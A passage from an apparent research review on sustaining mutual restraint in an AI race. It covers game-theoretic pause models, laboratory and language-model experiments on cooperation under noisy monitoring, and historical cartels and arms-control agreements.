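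That is a low bar. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 to the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to coerce the leader.

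### What the dates rest on

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). That paper put the American lead at four to eight months and gave about a year as a guess for how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. It also assumed, "for the sake of example", a full-speed takeoff of 18 months with a 75% risk of an AI takeover. Doubling the length of the takeoff only moves the last month in Gan's result from 18.9 to 19.1.

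The risks matter much more. The game's risks of 10% for a mutual pause and 40% for a race are assumptions, as are the values of survival and control. In Gan's simulation of the same scenario, a race carries an 80% risk and a full pause 2.3%. With those figures, a country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement lasts only the first few days, because avoiding a race is worth less.

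The low risk after a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it does, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe, compared with 79% if the follower continues its development to the end.

The game covers a single round of decisions, and the only punishment for cheating is the race that follows if it is found in time. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, the loss of future cooperation would also deter cheating, and less monitoring might be enough. False alarms would increase the monitoring needed. If there were a 10% chance that a false finding would end the pause and start a race, pausing would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. By a rough calculation with Gan's formulas, the countries would then need a window of almost ten months, and the agreement could hold only until about month 8.

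## Experiments with people and language models

The players in the models so far work out their best strategies exactly. Experiments can show whether people come close to this and which equilibrium they settle on, since most of the models allow both restraint and racing.

The usual experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma played for small amounts of money, where cooperation means restraint and defection means racing. After each round, a computer ends the game with a probability the players know. If players care only about their expected earnings, the probability of another round serves as the discount factor δ.

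### Shared signals of varying accuracy

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested the prediction that restraint is worth less when a shared signal is noisier. They had 240 students at Ohio State University play games with payoffs T = 28, R = 25, P = 16 and S = 15, and δ = 0.9. In the noisy treatments, partners could not see each other's moves. Instead, both saw the same randomly varying number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Each student played several games, usually with a new partner each time.

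The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation (the 9 points between 16 and 25) that students achieved once they had some experience. The theoretical maximum assumes that punishment always falls on both players.

| Signal | Theoretical maximum | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 85% |
| Standard error of 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| Standard error of 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| Standard error of 14 | 0% | 47% |
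| None | 0% | 27% |
| Exact, but a new partner every round | 0% | 42% |

Cooperation fell as noise increased, as theory predicted, but less steeply. Students did worse than the theoretical maximum when the signal was clear and better than that maximum when the signal was poor.

The surplus at high noise probably comes from a willingness to cooperate that people brought with them, not from poor monitoring working better than the theory allows. Students who changed partners every round could not punish anyone, yet they still achieved 42% of the gain, which is not significantly different from the 47% at the highest noise level. Monitoring seems to have added to cooperation only when the signal was reasonably clear. The payoffs also favored cooperation. In two other experiments with changing partners and less favorable payoffs, cooperation fell to about 5% or less.

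In theory, the best strategy is to cooperate until the signal is bad enough and then defect forever. At most noise levels, the students' behavior fitted a simpler rule: cooperate if the latest signal is above some threshold, and otherwise defect. They therefore cooperated again as soon as the signal rose back above the threshold.

### Moves that sometimes fail

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied accidental moves rather than unclear observation of moves. In games that lasted eight rounds on average, 384 people at Harvard could give up 2 points to give their partner a larger benefit. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

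When the benefit was only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. When it was larger, cooperation was also an equilibrium and people cooperated more:

| Benefit to partner | Chance of reversal | Cooperation | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
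| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Accidents in one move out of 16 did not reduce cooperation, apparently because people became more tolerant. Many said they had ignored a partner's first defection because they thought it was an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that, with a benefit of at least 4 points and a 1/8 chance of reversal, about 60% of people used a lenient strategy, most often one that punished only after two or three defections in a row. Two accidental defections in a row have only a 1 in 64 chance, so these strategies rarely punish a cooperative partner. Fewer than 10% of people used tit-for-tat, and nobody seems to have used Pavlov, although it was an equilibrium when the benefit was 8. Most of the leniency came from remembering several rounds rather than from forgiving at random,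 as generous tit-for-tat does.

Some of this tolerance could be exploited, because a player who waits for two defections in a row before punishing will hardly ever punish a partner who defects every other round. That makes the strategy unstable in theory. Few people, if any, took advantage of it, but a firm with analysts studying its rival's habits might. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications.

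### When each player sees a different signal

In theory, cooperation should be much harder when signals are private, because a simple trigger strategy fails and players must randomize in a delicate way. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three versions of one prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.9. In the first, players saw each other's moves exactly. In the second, both players saw a report on each player's move, and each report was wrong 10% of the time. In the third, the reports had the same error rate, but each player saw only the report on their partner's move.

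People cooperated about as often with private signals as with shared or exact ones. With private signals, partners were slightly less likely to make the same move, but they still matched much more often than chance would explain.

Players changed their strategies when reports of each other's moves were noisy. None of the main cooperative strategies was lenient when players had exact information, but all of them were when reports were noisy, whether shared or private. Players with private reports were slower to forgive than those with shared ones. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) concludes that these changes reduced the harm that noise did to players' payoffs.

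In theory, players dismiss a bad private report as a false alarm, and their partners take advantage of this by defecting. Human players also dismissed bad reports, but cooperation did not collapse because too few of their partners took advantage.

In theory, for players to keep each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, they must respond more strongly to a signal when it is less accurate, because a deviation then changes the signal less. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Matsushima and Toyama (2013) found in another experiment that people did the opposite, responding more strongly to the more accurate signal, as they would if they were simply judging whether their partner had defected. This suggests that people do not play the strategies that leave a rival indifferent, even when they manage to cooperate.

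Cooperation breaks down more easily in groups. Aoyagi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), in which members of a group met in changing pairs and saw only what happened in their own encounters. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that it was possible in theory.

### Faster responses

*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) cites strong evidence that quick responses help players cooperate when they can see each other's moves. In Friedman and Oprea's 2012 experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma for a limited time. The median rate of cooperation was 90% when they could change their moves almost continuously and close to zero when they could choose only once. Reasoning backward from the end of the game would predict no cooperation at any speed, but a player gains almost nothing from a surprise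 defection if the other can respond within moments.

Bigoni and colleagues then tested whether quick responses can do harm when the signal is noisy, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz had argued. Pairs of people at Tilburg University acted as two firms, each producing 3 or 4 units. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The firms saw only the market price, which fell by 1 on average for each extra unit but also varied at random with a standard deviation of 1.3. Depending on the treatment, they could change their output every one, two or three periods. The experimenters set the chance that the game would continue after each decision so that impatience per period was the same in every treatment.

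Theory predicts collusion only in the middle treatment. A firm that decides every period must judge its rival on a single noisy price, while one that decides every three periods leaves its rival too long to profit from cheating. The paper's payoffs and noise imply the following thresholds, if the firms are always punished together:

| Periods between decisions | Chance that the game continues | Chance needed for collusion | Cooperation without communication |
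|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.906 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.816 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.756 | 23% |

The differences in cooperation were not significant. This is unsurprising because the prediction depends on differences of 0.02 or less in the chance of continuing, which players could not notice during the game.

In a second set of sessions, players could chat before each game. Collusion became much more common in all three treatments, and it was significantly more common in the middle one than in the others, as the theory predicts. But timing had a small effect compared with chat. Without chat, players apparently failed to coordinate on collusion even where it was an equilibrium, so the limits described by the theory could have little effect.

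### Late information

A player may respond late because it can change its move only occasionally, or because it learns of its rival's move late. Cason and Khan (1999) tested the second kind of delay, in the only experiment on delayed information that either Aoyagi and Fréchette or Bigoni and colleagues mention. People repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared fund, and they learned one another's past contributions exactly, either at once or after a delay. The delay made no significant difference.

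This is weak evidence that lags are harmless. The game had a finite number of rounds, so selfish players who knew when it would end should have contributed nothing with or without a delay. A lag weakens the threat of later punishment, but that threat was probably not why people contributed. No laboratory experiment therefore seems to have directly tested the theoretical limits on the length of a lag.

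Late information can still help by correcting mistakes. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002), who sometimes gave players false figures for their own payoffs. Players colluded more when they found out afterwards which figures had been false than when they never found out.

### People in an AI race

None of the experiments above lets a player build up a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han made this possible by turning the model of Han and colleagues into a two-player game in which each player runs a company. In every round, safe development moves a company forward one step and unsafe development moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

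Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings from the race. The risk is a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, so with a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose it in half the rounds faces a 30% risk. A loser faces no such risk and keeps its earnings from the individual rounds.

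The payoffs in a single round are the same as in Han and colleagues' model, so the round is a deadlock, in which both players earn more if both choose unsafe development. The risk of a setback at the end of the race can reverse this. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before accounting for that risk. The unsafe pair therefore does worse once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

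The following table treats the race as one choice between always safe and always unsafe, and gives expected points for the three levels of risk in the experiment:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

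At risks between about 13% and 51%, this choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. A dilemma remains at higher risks because players can change their behavior from round to round and a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. For example, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60% and a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses unsafe development just once expects about 103 points instead of 59, with less than a 7% risk of a setback.

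When Fernández Domingos and Han included players who copy their rival's last move, unsafe development from the start was still the only equilibrium outcome at maximum risks of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safely and then copy the rival. Their model therefore predicts that nearly all choices will be unsafe at 60% and almost none at 90%.

Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The model matches these figures only if people respond very weakly to payoffs and often change strategy at random. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behavior.

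The lack of any response between 60% and 90% is a reason for caution about models in which greater danger makes restraint easier. But it doesn't directly test Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a setback in this experiment hurt only the winner, so a player who expected to lose had no reason to care about it.

The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had made one. People therefore respond to moves they can see, as the theory of punishment requires, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the rival's move from that of the events that led up to it.

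The evidence that falling behind makes people choose less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was only just significant and disappeared when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and both of their registered hypotheses failed.

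After every round, both players saw each other's move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. More than half of all choices were still unsafe, so information without lag or noise was not enough to ensure restraint in this short race for a large prize. A player who answered an unsafe move with another could stop the rival's lead from growing, but could not close the gap unless the rival later slowed down.

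### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares how often five of the models made unsafe choices with how often people did and with the evolutionary model's prediction.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
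| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

They also tested two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 came closest to the predicted pattern. It almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Over the first five rounds, Opus 5 chose unsafe development 33% of the time and Sonnet 5 22%.

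A model that makes few unsafe choices can still fail to sustain restraint against a rival, because that depends on how it responds when the rival races. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in these predictions for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano was the safest model tested, but it seems to have chosen safely out of habit rather than in response to its rival's moves, so an unsafe rival could probably have exploited it.

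GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its rival's last move had little weight (7%) in its choices. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did. A market of AI agents running on one model could therefore behave more uniformly than a group of people with the same average rate of unsafe choices, and the agents might all race or all hold back.

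When the prompt described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results of such an experiment therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table. This model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models would probably do much better, but the paper does not report the same test for them.

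In races with three to five players, neither GPT model's rate of unsafe choices rose or fell steadily with more players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Theoretical models of races with many competitors suggest that restraint should become harder as the number of players grows, but these experiments had few runs, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

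Pham and colleagues also review recent work on language models in repeated games. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models coordinated better when they had to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation varied with the model, the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. Pham and colleagues mention no experiment in which models saw each other's moves late or through noise.

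### From the laboratory to firms

The differences between treatments are a better guide to how firms would behave than the rates of cooperation. Students with changing partners achieved 42% of the possible gain, but that figure has no obvious counterpart among firms, whose managers answer to investors. The direction of a treatment's effect may still carry over to firms if the effect depends on incentives. In related work on the Harvard experiment, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found that concern for others did little to explain who cooperated when the payoffs strongly favored cooperation. The leniency seems to have been mainly strategic, so a selfish firm might also adopt it.

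Larger stakes could help or harm restraint. The Harvard players earned $22 on average and typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision. An AI developer can spend weeks deciding whether a rival's release breaks an agreement, which may prevent some hasty punishments. But it can also use that time to look for ways to cheat that a lenient rival would overlook.

The players also knew things that no AI developer knows, such as the exact error rate of the signal and the chance that the game would end. In the experiments with noise, defecting for one round did not give a player a permanent lead. The AI race game had permanent leads but no noise. No experiment described here combines unclear or late information with permanent leads, although AI developers face both.

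Experience may matter most. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's first games, students earned almost the same payoffs regardless of signal quality. By about the third game, payoffs differed because students with clear signals had learned to cooperate and those with poor signals had learned not to. AI developers have no practice races to learn from, so at first they may make less use of good information than experienced players do.

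## Cartels and arms agreements as test cases

Cartel members and hostile states have had to sustain restraint for years, with fortunes or national security at stake, even though their rivals could hide what they were doing. Their history is a harder test of the theory than laboratory experiments, but the evidence is less clear because many things changed at once.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

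From 1880 to 1886, the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of three to five railroads, set the rate for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast and allotted each member a share of the traffic. Cartels were still legal in the United States at the time. In a 2022 lecture, the economist Ellison described how the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the rail cars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much grain each railroad carried, but they could not see whether a railroad had secretly charged a shipper less than the official rate.

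In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tested whether railroad rates had switched between collusion and price wars, as Green and Porter's theory predicts, or had only followed costs and demand. Porter rejected the hypothesis of no switching. The official rate averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds when the railroads cooperated and about 16 cents in price wars. At the start of one price war, it dropped from 35 cents to 16 in a week, far too fast for a change in costs to explain.

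Researchers disagree about when the price wars took place. Porter distrusted the reports in the trade press and estimated the dates from rates and shipments instead. Figures in Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, imply the following numbers of weeks in which the cartel was not holding:

| Year | According to the press | Porter's estimate |
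|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 9 | 0 |
| Total (of 328) | 125 | 82 |

Mariuzzo and Walsh also used an 1893 Senate report that shows when the cartel departed from the recommended rate. The departures it lists total 77 weeks, close to Porter's estimate.

The cause of the price wars is harder to establish. If Green and Porter are right, a price war should last for some time and follow a sign that somebody may have cheated. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) found some support for this. By the estimates in the lecture, a price war had about a 7% chance of ending in any given week, so it lasted 14 or 15 weeks on average. Price wars were also somewhat more likely to start when total shipments were unusually high or one railroad had an unusually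 large share.

But these triggers were too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that secretly cut its rates could gain perhaps 10% in market share, while the chance of a price war rose by only a few percentage points. Ellison suggested two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to punish, in which case the railroads probably did cheat, as some weeks of suspiciously high demand suggest. Or Fink may have relied on a better signal that is missing from the surviving data. There were only 8 to 11 price wars, too few to settle the question.

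Mariuzzo and Walsh trace the breakdowns to surprises in the New York grain market. When corn prices there jumped unexpectedly, the railroads learned they had missed a boom, and none could be sure its rivals had missed it too. A typical surprise raised the chance of a breakdown by about 3 percentage points in the following week and, because breakdowns tended to persist, by about 15 points in the long run. Unusual market shares had no clear effect on the chance of a breakdown.

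This finding fits Green and Porter's theory, since outside shocks set off the punishments. It is still puzzling that the railroads fought at all, because they could see one another's shipments, and a member that carried too much could in theory have compensated the others instead.

Seasonal competition could also explain the cartel's breakdowns without relying on signals. Every spring the ice melted on the Great Lakes, and cheap shipping took much of the grain trade from the railroads. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, show in a simplified model that members who foresee a large and lasting fall in demand cannot sustain full collusion before it comes, much as players cannot sustain restraint when a race is about to end. However, Mariuzzo and Walsh found that breakdowns did not become more likely as the lakes' opening approached.

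*The JEC Revisited* attributes the railroad cartel's breakdowns to the railroads' heavy debts. A cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. In repeated-game terms, a firm struggling to pay its debts may act as if it had a low discount factor. But the comparison covers only two cartels, which may have differed in other ways.

### A cartel that investigated before it punished

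The Sugar Institute shows what rivals can do when they meet and talk. Fourteen firms with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity founded it in December 1927. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied it using more than 500 pages of notes that a refinery executive wrote about its weekly meetings in 1929 and 1930.

The Institute targeted secret discounts and did not set prices or quotas. Open price cuts were hardly a problem, because rivals matched them within minutes and buyers had learned to wait until they did. So the refiners regulated every practice that could disguise a discount, such as selling sound sugar as "damaged" or giving a favored customer extra time to pay. In terms of the theory, they made their signals clearer instead of increasing the punishment.

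These rules were expensive. Large buyers in Buffalo asked to receive their sugar by barge and would have paid the higher railroad rate, but the Institute refused because it feared that barge deliveries would create new ways to hide discounts.

Collusion still raised the refiners' margin by 20 to 25 cents per 100 pounds and brought their markup to roughly three quarters of what Genesove and Mullin consider a realistic monopoly level.

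Refiners still cheated, but the others rarely punished them in full. They usually held something like a trial first. In March 1929, one refiner accused another of cutting its price by loading barges free of charge, and the two argued about what "free on board" meant. In another case, an investigator reported a discount on a large quantity of powdered sugar that turned out to be a discount on one barrel of caked sugar. A price war over either incident might have punished an honest mistake.

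If the accusation was true, the offender usually stopped and the matter ended there. If the violation continued, the other refiners matched it. When one refiner let customers take delivery late, for instance, its rivals did too. Refiners threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in parts of the South, where violations were frequent and of many kinds.

Genesove and Mullin contrast this with Green and Porter's cartel, which prevents cheating by sometimes punishing innocent members, whereas the refiners accepted some cheating to avoid doing so. The refiners behaved like the lenient players in the experiments with noise, but they also had a way to find out what had happened. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* tests the same theories using the records of a bromine cartel that operated before the First World War. Genesove and Mullin credit Levenstein with showing that cartels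 do not always respond to cheating by returning to competition.

Information also let refiners impose small punishments faster. Refiners had agreed to make customers take delivery within 30 days, but a refiner could not tell how strictly its rivals enforced this until the deadline had passed. The Institute then began to circulate weekly figures on undelivered sugar. Refiners could see who was lagging in enforcement and almost immediately relax their own to match.

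The punishments may have been mild partly because refiners sold sugar through brokers, who earned a commission on every sale and so had their own reasons to offer secret discounts. A discount was therefore weak evidence that the refiner itself had cheated, and it would have been hard to get brokers to follow the rules one month and ignore them the next. The law also mattered because the Institute's lawyer would not let members discuss quotas, which ruled out most schemes for compensating a firm that had lost sales. In 1936 the Supreme Court found the Institute's practices illegal.

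### Cartels that reported their sales and paid compensation

Later cartels secretly went further. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, found the same design in many industries. Members agreed on sales quotas and regularly reported their own sales, and in many of these cartels, members who sold too much compensated those who sold too little. The lysine cartel worked this way. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, Swiss auditors checked the reports. At one meeting, members decided that one firm had to buy 7,000 tons from a rival, and it seems to have done so. Earlier, under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 for each extra ton, and one that fell short received $2 for each missing ton.

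Compensation makes it less profitable to take sales from rivals. Suppose each of five firms pays 8 cents for every pound it sells, divided equally among the other four. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 8 cents a pound and loses the 2 cents it would have received if the rival had made the sale. Taking the sale therefore costs it an extra 10 cents a pound, which gives it less reason to undercut the agreed price.

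The weakness is that each firm can save money by underreporting its sales. A firm can prove with an invoice that it made a sale, but it can't prove that it made no others. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting can still be an equilibrium if the cartel becomes more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides a sale then avoids the payment but puts its future profits at risk.

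Weak demand also lowers the total, so the cartel sometimes collapses even when no firm has cheated. This loss remains no matter how patient the firms are. The scheme also needs fairly steady demand. If every level of demand within some range is equally likely, the highest level must be less than three times the lowest with three firms, and less than twice the lowest with four. The same formula gives a limit of about 1.7 times for five firms.

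Real firms did hide some sales. Ajinomoto, the largest lysine producer, concealed 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its quota for 1992. The agreement survived this and lasted until antitrust investigators ended it. The European Commission later compared the carbonless paper cartel's sales reports with actual sales and found them accurate.

In theory, the threat of collapse keeps cartel members' reports honest, but this part of the theory has the least evidence behind it. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little sign that members discussed what would make the cartel collapse, and even the steel agreement did not specify what would happen if a member refused to pay. The threat may have been too obvious to write down. Firms may also have had other reasons to keep to the agreements. The American company Archer Daniels Midland belonged to both the lysine and the citric acid cartels,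 so if it had cheated in one, it might have lost the benefits of the other.

### Three arms agreements

States usually cannot fine each other, and a rival's response may take years. The table shows how long it took in three cases.

| Agreement | Racing began | When the other side knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium (1958) | September 1961 | at once | underground tests after two weeks, atmospheric tests after almost eight months |
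| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | from the start | suspicion by 1980, strong evidence from 1989 | diplomatic pressure |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (in force 1988) | by the late 2000s, according to the United States | the United States raised it with Russia in 2013 | American withdrawal in 2019 |

By early November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. Schelling used this moratorium as his example of restraint without trust. Each side could detect most explosions in the atmosphere from far away but could not see the other's preparations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume. The first explosion came on September 1, shortly after a public announcement, and more than 50 others followed in about two months, including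 the most powerful bomb ever tested.

The United States knew about the Soviet tests immediately, so better detection would not have helped it much. Nearly all of the delay before its reply was preparation time, because it had not stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing. Inspectors who saw the Soviet preparations could have shortened the delay, but so could a test site ready for use.

The Soviet decision to resume testing also had other possible causes. The two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, and France, which had not joined the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960. The United States had declared at the end of 1959 that it was free to resume testing, although it promised to give notice first. Neither side could therefore count on restraint lasting long. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, which were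 the hardest to detect from a distance.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The scale of the program became clear only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992.

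The lag from 1975 to 1989 was 14 years. With the example payoffs, a fixed lag that long can't sustain restraint if the rivals discount the future at 5% a year or more.

But earlier news of the Soviet program might not have changed much, because the United States was not holding back in return for Soviet restraint. It had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons were enough. If one side prefers restraint whatever the other does, its rival need not fear retaliation for cheating. The lack of inspection probably also did harm because inspectors might have reassured the Soviet side as well as exposed it. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet program, wrote that he believed the Americans had a similar one until he visited their former sites in 1991.

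In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Inspections continued for 13 years, and each side kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The treaty held for about two decades. The United States later concluded that Russia had secretly tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

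The timing suggests that inspection mattered, since the breach the United States alleged came after inspections ended in 2001. Yet inspectors at a factory gate might have missed a different missile that Russia built and tested elsewhere. Better relations after 1987 would also have made the treaty easier to keep. Later, the missiles became more attractive to both countries as other countries, especially China, built many of their own.

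The United States withdrew six years after its first complaint, a delay that had little to do with detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. More charitably, the United States may have been doing what the sugar refiners did, accusing the offender and giving it a chance to stop. The refiners could do this because most offenses were small and easy to match, but a state that waits while its rival deploys a new weapon may lose much more.

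States also cannot rely on keeping the information they have. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of the New START Treaty on long-range nuclear weapons a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most of the models treat the quality of monitoring as fixed, but in this case one of the players could reduce it.

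### When inspection is itself a danger

States seldom agree to inspection, even though it can expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors also learn other things. For example, a visit meant to show that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side look.

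In one model of arms agreements, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. An agreement must give the watching state a good enough chance of detecting cheating, without revealing so much that it would rather attack or return to an arms race than keep the agreement.

These requirements conflict in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose that in each short period, secret arming costs 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 20. The expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agreement saves the two states 3 in total, which they can divide. A state that arms loses its share if inspectors catch it. It also loses its share if it succeeds, because new weapons are impossible to hide.

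| Chance that inspection reveals secret arming | Share needed to deter arming | Left for the inspecting state |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The inspecting state will break the agreement if it can gain more than its own share by attacking. Perfect inspection would not work if it revealed enough to make an attack worth 2. Less intrusive inspection would make an attack less attractive, but would also leave the inspecting state with less to lose. If the gain from attacking exceeds the value in the last column at every level of inspection, no agreement is possible.

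Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. Under a real agreement, inspection costs money, as in Gan's model, and reveals secrets.

Their evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had no banned weapons programs left to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003.
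- **The great powers between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count reliably without any inspectors.
- **The Cold War.** The superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little else.

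Iraq is the most persuasive case. A government that says it refuses inspection for fear of spies may really be hiding a violation, as the Soviet Union was with its biological weapons, but Iraq had no such violation. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried most about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. That also fits the argument, except that the observer he feared was a third country.

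The same trade-off helps explain the three arms agreements. The 1963 test ban covered explosions that each side could detect from home. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would have to enter vaccine plants and defense laboratories, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for such inspections partly to protect military and commercial secrets. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so inspectors saw mainly weapons that were about to be destroyed. American inspectors could X-ray missile containers leaving the Soviet factory but could not enter the factory itself.

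Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

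### How well the theory fits, and what the record leaves out

The cases match the theory's predictions about information better than its predictions about punishment. Rivals tended to limit what they could see, such as posted prices, large warships and atmospheric tests, and they worked hard to see more. But they punished less, and later, than the strategies in the models require. They also cheated, which players in most of the models never do in equilibrium. Refiners and governments apparently did not expect full retaliation for every breach, and they were usually right.

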